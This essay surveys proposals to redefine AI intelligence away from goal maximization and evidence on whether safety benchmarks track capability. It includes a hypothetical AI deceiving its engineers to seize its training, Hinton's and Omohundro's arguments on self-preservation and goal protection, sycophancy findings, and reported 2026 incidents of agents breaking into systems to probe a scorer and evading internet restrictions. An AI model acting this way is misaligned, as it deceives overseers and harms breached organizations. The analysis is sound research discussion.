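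This works only for activities with the right causal structure. Among the things a mathematician can do *as mathematics*, the best work must also be roughly the work that most helps the future of mathematics. Grietzer mentions a strange exception, in which a billionaire promises mathematics 100 billion dollars if a famous mathematician does some long division by hand, but the condition normally holds, and that protects the practice. Scientists who each tried to maximize the spread of truth, as they saw it, would have reasons to use fraud and bribery. If they try to spread it only through good scientific work, other scientists can check whether they are right.

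He treats virtues such as honesty and kindness as practices that people can bring to any activity. To choose an action, an AI would add two scores, one for how well the action itself shows the virtue and one for how much of the virtue the AI can expect to show later. Both scores are capped, the second at a lower level.

Suppose an AI can score up to 10 for the transparency of its present action. For n later transparent acts, it scores 3n / (n + 100), which is always less than 3. These numbers are invented.

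| Action | Score now | Transparent acts later | Score for later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers its engineers' questions fully | 9 | 100 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Answers slightly less fully, but builds a log that they can always inspect | 8.5 | 500 | 2.5 | 11.0 |
| Deceives them and takes over its own training | 0 | 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

An AI that maximized the number of transparent acts would deceive. Under Grietzer's rule, it would build the log instead, because no amount of future transparency can make up for a serious deception now.

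The rule is still a utility function, and Grietzer concedes in a footnote that one can describe such an agent as maximizing expected utility. But the function now gives a lot of weight to how the agent acts, and it relies on the AI rating its own actions correctly. An AI that counted a misleading but literally true answer as transparent would readily give such answers.

Grietzer finds it harder to say where a practice ends. Opening a programming tool might count as doing mathematics, but turning the Earth into computers presumably doesn't. He thinks many practices need *support practices* with their own standards, as a couple's relationship may need a therapist. But a therapist AI on Mars could support one couple very well and still strip the Earth for computing power. He answers that general virtues such as kindness must govern every practice, so an AI's safety depends on those virtues after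 all.

### One essay, three assistants

Suppose a student has written half of a history essay due at midnight and asks an assistant to finish it. The university lets students get comments from an AI but not submit text written by one.

If a goal-maximizing assistant is given the goal of getting the best possible grade, it writes the missing half of the student's essay, imitates her style and makes the text hard to detect as AI-written. An assistant of Russell's kind would first ask whether she cares more about the grade or about learning history. If she consistently cared only about the grade, it might still write the ending, unless it gave weight to the preferences of her teacher and the other students.

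An assistant that follows the norms of its role starts with what students, teachers and the university have agreed. It declines to write the ending, but comments on the draft, helps her plan the two hours she has left and perhaps suggests asking for an extension.

A practice-based assistant treats a student's essay as part of her learning to write history, and its own job as helping her learn. It might notice that her draft blames the French Revolution on both bread prices and new ideas, and ask which she thinks mattered more. Her answer could become the essay's conclusion.

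With these rules, the last two assistants behave much alike. They differ more if the facts change.

| Change in the situation | Maximizes her grade | Follows the norms of its role | Supports the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The university allows text written by an AI | Writes the ending | Writes the ending | Tries to help her work it out herself |
| The university bans all help from AI | Writes the ending and hides it | Stops | Wants to continue, but can't do so honestly |
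| She needs a letter to her landlord instead | Has no opinion unless this affects her grade | Writes the letter | Writes the letter, since she isn't trying to learn anything from it |

The first assistant would be more attractive if it maximized how much she learns during her whole degree. It too would then ask about bread prices. But if it calculated that failing this course would teach her to start earlier, it would have a reason to sabotage the draft. The practice-based assistant wouldn't do that, because sabotage is terrible teaching whatever it leads to. This is probably the clearest practical difference between the accounts, and it appears only when harming or deceiving someone now would bring more of a good thing later.

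### Minds with goals of their own

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that a highly intelligent machine would simply accept goals from people. In her 2022 Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she criticizes the usual picture of a machine that surpasses people at every cognitive task but has no common sense, and no goal until somebody inserts one. She argues that human intelligence is bound up with goals, values, a sense of self and social surroundings, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests it could be separated from them. She thinks an intelligent machine's goals would more likely develop through its own social and cultural upbringing. In her view, researchers can't define the alignment problem until they understand intelligence better.

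Findings about human psychology are weak evidence about machines, which are made in a completely different way. Judging by language models, she seems to have been partly wrong, since a user can give a coding agent a new task in one sentence and it will work on it for hours. But the models also have general habits, such as trying to please the user, that nobody gave them as goals. They picked these up in training, which is at least a little like an upbringing.

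*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) similarly defines general intelligence as the ability of an autonomous agent to exploit its environment on its own behalf, productively and creatively, even in very novel situations. Minai models this intelligence on animals, which have drives such as hunger, curiosity and self-preservation, and keep learning throughout their lives.

Minai then lists attributes that make an agent safe, such as obedience, reliability and honesty. He also lists those that make it useful: autonomy, imagination, motivation of its own and lifelong learning. He thinks even a robot waiter would need everything on the second list, because otherwise it would constantly ask for instructions. But an agent that can imagine new plans can also imagine ways to deceive people, and one that never stops learning may unlearn its good behaviour. People should therefore expect only *bounded alignment*,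 in which the agent's behaviour is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects. This is roughly what they expect from well-behaved people and trained animals.

Much of this follows from the definition. If intelligence means exploiting one's surroundings on one's own behalf, then a fully obedient machine can't be generally intelligent. Drexler would reply that a waiter's job doesn't require self-preservation, and today's coding agents do much harder jobs without an animal's drives. The comparison with people is also less reassuring than it sounds. If a system makes a million decisions a day and 99.99% are acceptable, it makes 100 unacceptable ones daily, and a system that runs a power grid can do much more damage than a badly behaved waiter.

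Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argued at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that any intelligent agent would soon try to stay alive and gain more control, and that people wouldn't be able to keep a much cleverer machine submissive. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore suggested building something like maternal instincts into machines, so that they would care about people. He thought most such machines wouldn't want to lose these instincts, because they wouldn't want people to die.

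Omohundro had warned that a machine would protect its goals from change, and Hinton hopes to benefit from this tendency. But if engineers got the instinct slightly wrong, the machine would protect the mistake just as firmly. A baby's control over its mother is also limited. It can get her to feed it at night, but it can't decide where the family lives. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton, saying that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. Her view is close to the objection about paternalism, on a much larger scale.

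Hinton proposes adding something to intelligence more than redefining it. He thinks a machine could be extremely intelligent without caring about anyone, which is why he wants to build caring into machines.

### Orthogonality and what training produces

That is also what Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies. Wright and Sparks wouldn't call a superb planner that only cares about paperclips intelligent, but renaming it doesn't make it less possible or dangerous. Engineers can aim for a better ideal of rationality, but the ideal doesn't rule out powerful machines that fall short of it. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents don't have to maximize expected utility, but some agents still might. Grietzer allows that single-minded optimizers may well be a natural type of agent too, although his title suggests that he has abandoned the orthogonality thesis.

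Refuting the thesis would require two stronger claims. The first is that a mind can't become very good at reasoning without discovering which ends are worth pursuing. Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything to discover. The second is that a mind that discovered this would act on it. Sherlock is a problem for this claim, since he knows he should stop taking the drug. Similarly, a machine could understand kindness in great detail and use that understanding to manipulate people.

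The critics' better reply is that the dispute should be about the minds that training will actually produce, because engineers don't pick a mind at random from all the possible ones. A contributor to *Agency is not a natural kind* points out that human behaviour is a loose bundle of evolved and learned habits, with some inconsistencies and gaps in its preferences. Language models first learn from human writing, and the contributor thinks they end up with a fairly good copy of human psychology. If so, they may start out closer to Grietzer's practitioner than to Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. *Aligning to Virtues* proposes training AI to have ordinary virtues such as integrity and kindness, and one reader concludes that training data should contain plenty of work by and about virtuous people.

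But human writing also contains the thoughts of fraudsters and tyrants, and after a model has learned from text, companies train it further by rewarding it for results. Dharna and colleagues' collection shows that trained systems still exploit badly stated objectives. So the two kinds of training may push a model in different directions, and it isn't clear which will matter more as companies use more reward-based training.

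Grietzer thinks practices can survive this pressure. If honest behaviour leads to success, training reinforces it, and the AI becomes more honest. He contrasts this with a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy, then increases the police budget whenever they report an enemy, which soon gives the police their own reasons to find enemies. However, power-seeking also reinforces itself, probably more reliably than kindness does. Grietzer partly deals with this by requiring that good behaviour usually also bring the means to continue it. For example, an actor who performs well in a regional theatre meets better directors, and can get good roles without first seeking power. The same would have to be true of honest AIs in training, which depends on what companies decide to reward.

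A reader commenting on The Gradient's newsletter asks why human practices should be natural for a machine at all. If it is a machine's nature to optimize, the reader argues, then "promote x x-ingly" only tells it to optimize optimally. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, gives a fuller version of this doubt. Fourie starts from Aristotle, as Sparks and Wright do, but reaches a nearly opposite view of what a machine can be. Fourie compares AI systems to a bed, which has a purpose only because people made it for sleeping on, rather than to an oak, which grows according to its own nature. The ends of AI systems likewise come from the people who design, train and use them. Fourie argues that a long-term end brings the drives that Omohundro described, so people should manage these drives rather than expect technical fixes to eliminate them.

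### What anyone has built

Very little of this exists in a working system. Sparks and Wright say nobody has developed the formal tools for an Aristotelian assistant. Such an assistant would have to infer good ends from what people do, which is harder than inferring their preferences. Grietzer reports no experiment, but he describes how one might train a model his way. A language model would rate how well each action shows a given virtue, and training would reward high ratings up to a limit. The trained model would then help produce a better rater. Minai doesn't say how often "almost always" is, so nobody could yet test whether a system meets his standard. Hinton admitted he didn't know how to build maternal instincts.

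Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can build on more existing work. Logicians have long had formal systems for reasoning about duties and for finding out which arguments survive objections. These systems still need to be connected to machine learning. One suggestion is to have such a system generate consistent sets of moral judgments and train a language model on them. Thornley and colleagues have taken the work on preferential gaps furthest. In 2024 they trained simple agents in small grid worlds to do well in both short and long runs without favouring either, a first step towards a machine with no preference about when it is switched off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this method may not work for an assistant that switches between tasks, and that it is unclear how to build such gaps into large systems.

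The closest method in commercial use is probably *constitutional AI*, in which a language model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, then learns from the revisions. Those principles can include the norms of a role, so a company could train an assistant to comment on a student's draft but decline to finish it. However, the method rewards the model for giving such answers regardless of why it gives them. An assistant that declines may be weighing reasons, following the norms of a tutor or repeating a pattern from its training, and researchers would have to test it on much less familiar requests to find out which.

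## What the two groups of calls share, and what became of them

After these calls, companies typically adopt a technique that resembles part of what a critic asked for, as with Constitutional AI, but go on judging success much as before. The table compares the main cases. In it, "test" means any evidence that could show the critic was right.

| Call | Target | Motive | Replacement | Test | Outcome by late 2026 |
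|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Thinking as explicit rules | Capability | Nothing that anyone could build | Symbolic AI stalls | Right about common sense, wrong about chess and digital computers |
| Brooks, 1987–91 | Central models of the world | Capability | Layers that link sensing to action | Robots that work in ordinary rooms | Influenced robotics, but many later robots use maps |
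| Russell, 1991–97 | Perfect rationality | Capability | The best program for a given machine | Better decisions under deadlines | Useful in cognitive science, rare in companies |
| Chollet, 2019 | Skill as the measure | Capability | Efficiency at learning new skills | ARC puzzles and games | Companies compete on the scores, which leave out part of the definition |
| Russell, 2019 | Fixed objectives | Alignment | Machines unsure of what people want | Powerful machines that people can still correct | Companies learn rewards from people, then treat them as fixed |
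| Drexler, 2019 | Intelligence as an agent | Alignment | Services with limited tasks | Great capability without open-ended agents | General models do the tasks, often as agents |
| Dafoe and colleagues, 2020–21 | Intelligence of single agents | Both | Skill at cooperating | Games with unfamiliar partners | A new research area with its own benchmarks |
| Holtman, 2021 | Reward maximization alone | Alignment | Filters and altered world models | Safeguards that hold under pressure | Filters are routine, but editing a network's beliefs is unreliable |
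| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Intelligence tied to agency | Alignment | A predictor without goals | A large working model | Mostly theory |
| Critics of instrumental rationality, 2022–26 | Skill at means, whatever the ends | Alignment | Good ends, norms or virtues | None that people agree on | Very little built |

Nearly all these critics complain that researchers credit a machine with work that people did for it. Dreyfus and Brooks said that people had picked out what mattered in a problem, and Chollet said that they had supplied knowledge and practice. Russell later argued that people supply the objective and get it wrong.

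The capability-driven critics think people mostly supply knowledge of how to do a task, which a machine can in principle learn for itself, while the alignment-driven critics think people decide what the machine should do and for whom. A machine can learn a lot about people's wishes, but someone still has to decide whose wishes count.

### Was there a shift?

The dates in the table fit the shift from capability to alignment that Holtman described. Every call before 2019 is about capability, and most of the later ones are about alignment. But ten well-known cases aren't a random sample, and anyone illustrating a shift tends to remember the cases that fit it.

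Nobody seems to have counted these calls, and the nearest substitute is a count of AI safety papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that its chosen venues accepted 34 such papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. These percentages imply that the total number of papers roughly tripled, which explains part of the increase, but the share about safety still grew about thirteenfold. The share about AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. Ethics papers outnumbered safety papers by about nine to one in 2020, but by 2025 there were slightly fewer of them than safety papers.

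Other counts give different figures because they differ in what they include. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covered only generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025. It classed 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14%) and 255 of 1,272 corporate papers (20%) as about safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing.

Interest in safety has risen, but most safety work doesn't call for a new definition of intelligence. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which dates the growth from 2016, found that a significant part of the literature is about safe reinforcement learning, where researchers usually keep reward maximization and try to make it less harmful. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) examined 85 papers in full and found mainly technical methods and proposals for how to think about value alignment. Those proposals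 are closer to what Holtman meant, though researchers can rethink alignment without redefining intelligence.

Counting is harder still because "alignment" has several meanings. Jha and colleagues distinguish three: reliably doing what users ask, avoiding harm to society, and not taking over. Work on making a language model invent fewer facts is alignment in the first sense, but someone worried about takeover might object to it because it makes the model more competent without making its goals safer.

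Worries about alignment are also older than every call in the table. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote in *Science* that people who use a machine they can't effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the scoring doesn't match what the country wants, the machine might win on points and sacrifice everything people care about, including the country's survival. Russell's argument is much the same, but Wiener didn't propose a new definition of intelligence.

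Joseph Weizenbaum came much closer to doing so. At MIT in the 1960s, he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed that people confided in it. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* argues that intelligence is meaningless without a frame of reference, so people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. He also thought that computers shouldn't make certain decisions, such as a judge's, even if they became able to. John McCarthy, who had given the field its name, called the book moralistic and incoherent. Weizenbaum was more afraid of what people would hand over to machines than of machines pursuing the wrong goal, but he is still a real exception to Holtman's history, which can still be right about most calls.

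Calls motivated by capability also continued. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a machine that learns a world model, uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Designers fix part of the cost in advance, and the machine learns to predict the rest. LeCun mainly wanted to make machines more capable, because he thought existing systems understood the physical world too poorly to plan in it. He later presented the design as a way to make them safe too, since designers could assign a very high cost to injuring someone. Russell's objection would still apply, because designers would have to specify those costs correctly. LeCun has since left Meta to develop world models at his own company. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still didn't consider language models a viable path to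 human-level intelligence.

It may be more revealing to divide these critics by what they think intelligence is than by their motives. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realists, who treat intelligence as one universal capacity, from pluralists, who see many capacities that depend on the environment. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distances and directions it has travelled, which works on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest. A pluralist concludes that no common scale can rank the ant against an animal that uses landmarks, while a realist replies that both animals are solving the same path-planning problem.

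This division puts Chollet on the same side as Legg and Hutter, whose measure he rejected. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists worry mainly about superintelligence and look for one general solution, while pluralists expect different dangers in different settings. Bengio and Weizenbaum fit this pattern well, but Drexler doesn't, since he breaks general intelligence up into many services and still takes superintelligence seriously. Oldenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that if pluralists count every way of coping with an environment as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

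### Whether redesigning intelligence has paid

Richard Sutton, one of the researchers behind *Reward is enough*, thinks that most attempts to design intelligence from ideas about the mind have been a waste of effort. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers build what they know about a task into their system.
2. This helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
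3. Progress levels off.
4. Somebody overtakes them with a general method, search or learning, that can use far more computing power.

Deep Blue won by searching a huge number of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that people should stop building their own ideas about space, objects or other agents into AI systems, and build in only methods that can discover such things.

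Brooks replied six days later, in *A Better Lesson*, that this human effort had moved elsewhere. He points out that people had designed the leading image recognition networks to treat an object as the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. Learning this from examples would have taken many times more computation. He also cites a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know stop signs are red, so they don't make that mistake. To correct it, a developer could add millions of labelled pictures, but in Brooks's view the people who label them are building in knowledge too. He wants to compare the total cost of each approach, including power. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20.

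The capability-driven critics tended to be right that machines lacked certain abilities, but wrong about how machines would gain them. Sutton has been right about the general direction so far. By learning from more data with more computing power, language models gained many of the abilities that Dreyfus and Brooks found missing, and the best ARC scores also came from large general models. Brooks was right that people still do much of the work, such as choosing the data, designing training tasks and building harnesses. He also said the rising cost wasn't sustainable, but companies have kept paying it.

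Sutton's lesson applies much less to the alignment-driven calls. More computing power can help an AI find more profitable strategies, but it doesn't determine how much profit the company should give up to treat customers fairly. Holtman's hand-written legal filter looks like what Sutton warns against. A learning system might eventually identify illegal actions more accurately than the filter does, but somebody would still have to decide that the system must obey the law even when breaking it is profitable.

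### Better machines and predicted failures

A critic concerned with capability can win the argument by building a better machine, but critics concerned with alignment make predictions about machines far more capable than today's, which nobody can test yet. A weak machine may behave well only because it is weak, and waiting to test a strong one is dangerous. Researchers therefore test current models for qualities such as honesty and fairness, and hope the results help predict how later models will behave.

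Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether such tests measure anything other than capability. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% means that they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

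| Benchmark | What a safer model does | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes what is right in everyday situations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite attempts to trick it | −31% |
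| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company can train a bigger model, score higher on these benchmarks, and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

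The negative results matter more for the alignment-driven critics. The more capable models were better at recognizing right and wrong but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. This fits the orthogonality thesis and counts against the hope that machines will behave well once they understand ethics. Training chatbots to please people can't be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues found nearly the same trend for sycophancy in models without chat training. The evidence is limited, since the models differed in many ways besides capability.

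Ren and colleagues' own bitter lesson is that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that more computing power won't solve. They also call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm", because intuitive arguments predicted poorly which benchmarks would track capability. This is a serious criticism of calls that rest almost entirely on such arguments. But correlations across the chat models of 2024 can't show how a much more powerful system will behave either.

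Later checks partly support this. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to scores on capability benchmarks than to scores on others of their own kind. In one bias test, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues note that companies releasing a new model often report accuracy on this test as their only measure of bias.

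Tests of refusal were better at measuring something other than general ability, since models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The scoring method also mattered a great deal. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge gave results more similar to one another than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing did.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models acting as agents. Scores on general knowledge had a correlation of 60% with success at customer service tasks, but −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and only 8% with resisting jailbreaks. When they added more models, the last two correlations changed to −16% and 34%. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −64% among seven models, also disappeared when they had results for 18. They describe their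 analysis as exploratory, and these changes show that correlations across a small set of models are weak evidence.

Some results are closer to what the alignment-driven critics predicted. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents in several benchmarks took actions they had recognized as unsafe. It also found preliminary evidence that more capable models are sometimes easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. Independent checks are rare, though. In the pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), none of the alignment papers examined had been independently verified, although most were open about their limitations.

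### What researchers and companies have taken up

Russell was in a good position to change what students learn, because he and Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook. Earlier editions taught the standard model. The preface to the fourth edition, from 2020, drops the assumption that the system knows the objective, and the book explains assistance games. Most chapters still teach methods such as search and planning for problems with a stated goal. This is sensible because the methods work, but a student can learn most of the book without using the new definition.

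Researchers seem sympathetic to both kinds of criticism. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Yet about 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems. The forecast about scaling predates the models of 2026, and none of the three figures shows which definition of intelligence the respondents use in their own work.

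OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's definitions of AGI have changed little and still don't require good goals. Companies use separate documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, to set out how their models should behave. This is closer to Holtman's proposal to add requirements than to Russell's proposal to change the aim.

The incidents of 2026 gave companies a reason to reconsider. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This behavior closely matched what critics of reward maximization had warned about.

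OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and by tightening its controls. After another agent got around its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI paused further training and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, halted external cybersecurity evaluations, paused some of its riskier training and later promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Both companies relied on pauses, monitoring and containment, and neither announced a new definition of what it was trying to build. This is at most weak evidence that they rejected the critics' argument, because containment is the obvious first response to a break-in and a change of foundations would take years.

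### Why the definition survives

Holtman's explanation is that technical experts would rather build to a specification than negotiate one. He thinks machine learning attracts people partly because it promises a career without politics, where success is measured by benchmarks. He also suspects that many technologists like the idea of AI systems learning rewards from people because they hope to avoid difficult conversations with everyone affected. He advises people to stop pushing these researchers and let others do much of the work, since many alignment problems belong to politics and systems engineering.

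Holtman's explanation fits the kind of safety work that has spread. Amodei and colleagues' list of problems gave researchers well-defined tasks, and human feedback gives them a number to maximize. But Holtman's evidence is his own experience, and his explanation doesn't account for the resistance to Brooks, who wasn't asking anyone to negotiate. Companies have also found people to write long specifications now that their products need them, although their own employees do most of the writing and the people affected have little say.

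*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) offers an explanation that could apply to both groups of calls. It argues that once one type of model becomes dominant, it influences how researchers evaluate its rivals. As deep learning rose, researchers paid more attention to tests with plenty of data and computing power, where it does well. Preferring such tests also means accepting social consequences such as more power for organizations that can afford the computers, less privacy and more harm to the environment. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) similarly argues that accuracy and efficiency look purely technical but become political when researchers decide how to measure them and what to rank below them.

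On this account, a new definition is at a disadvantage because people judge it by the old one's tests. One of Holtman's altered planners earns less reward by design, and a Scientist AI that only answers questions would fail a benchmark for completing tasks. Chollet avoided this problem by supplying a new test, which the leading companies eventually competed to pass. But they treated it as one more score to raise, as Holtman would expect from people who like a ready-made specification. Dotan and Milli's account therefore better explains which calls get attention, while Holtman's better explains why researchers adopt only the test.

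Some researchers have considered the critics' arguments and disagree. The standard model keeps producing more capable systems. Symbolic AI lost its dominance only when it stopped producing results, and that hasn't happened to reward maximization.
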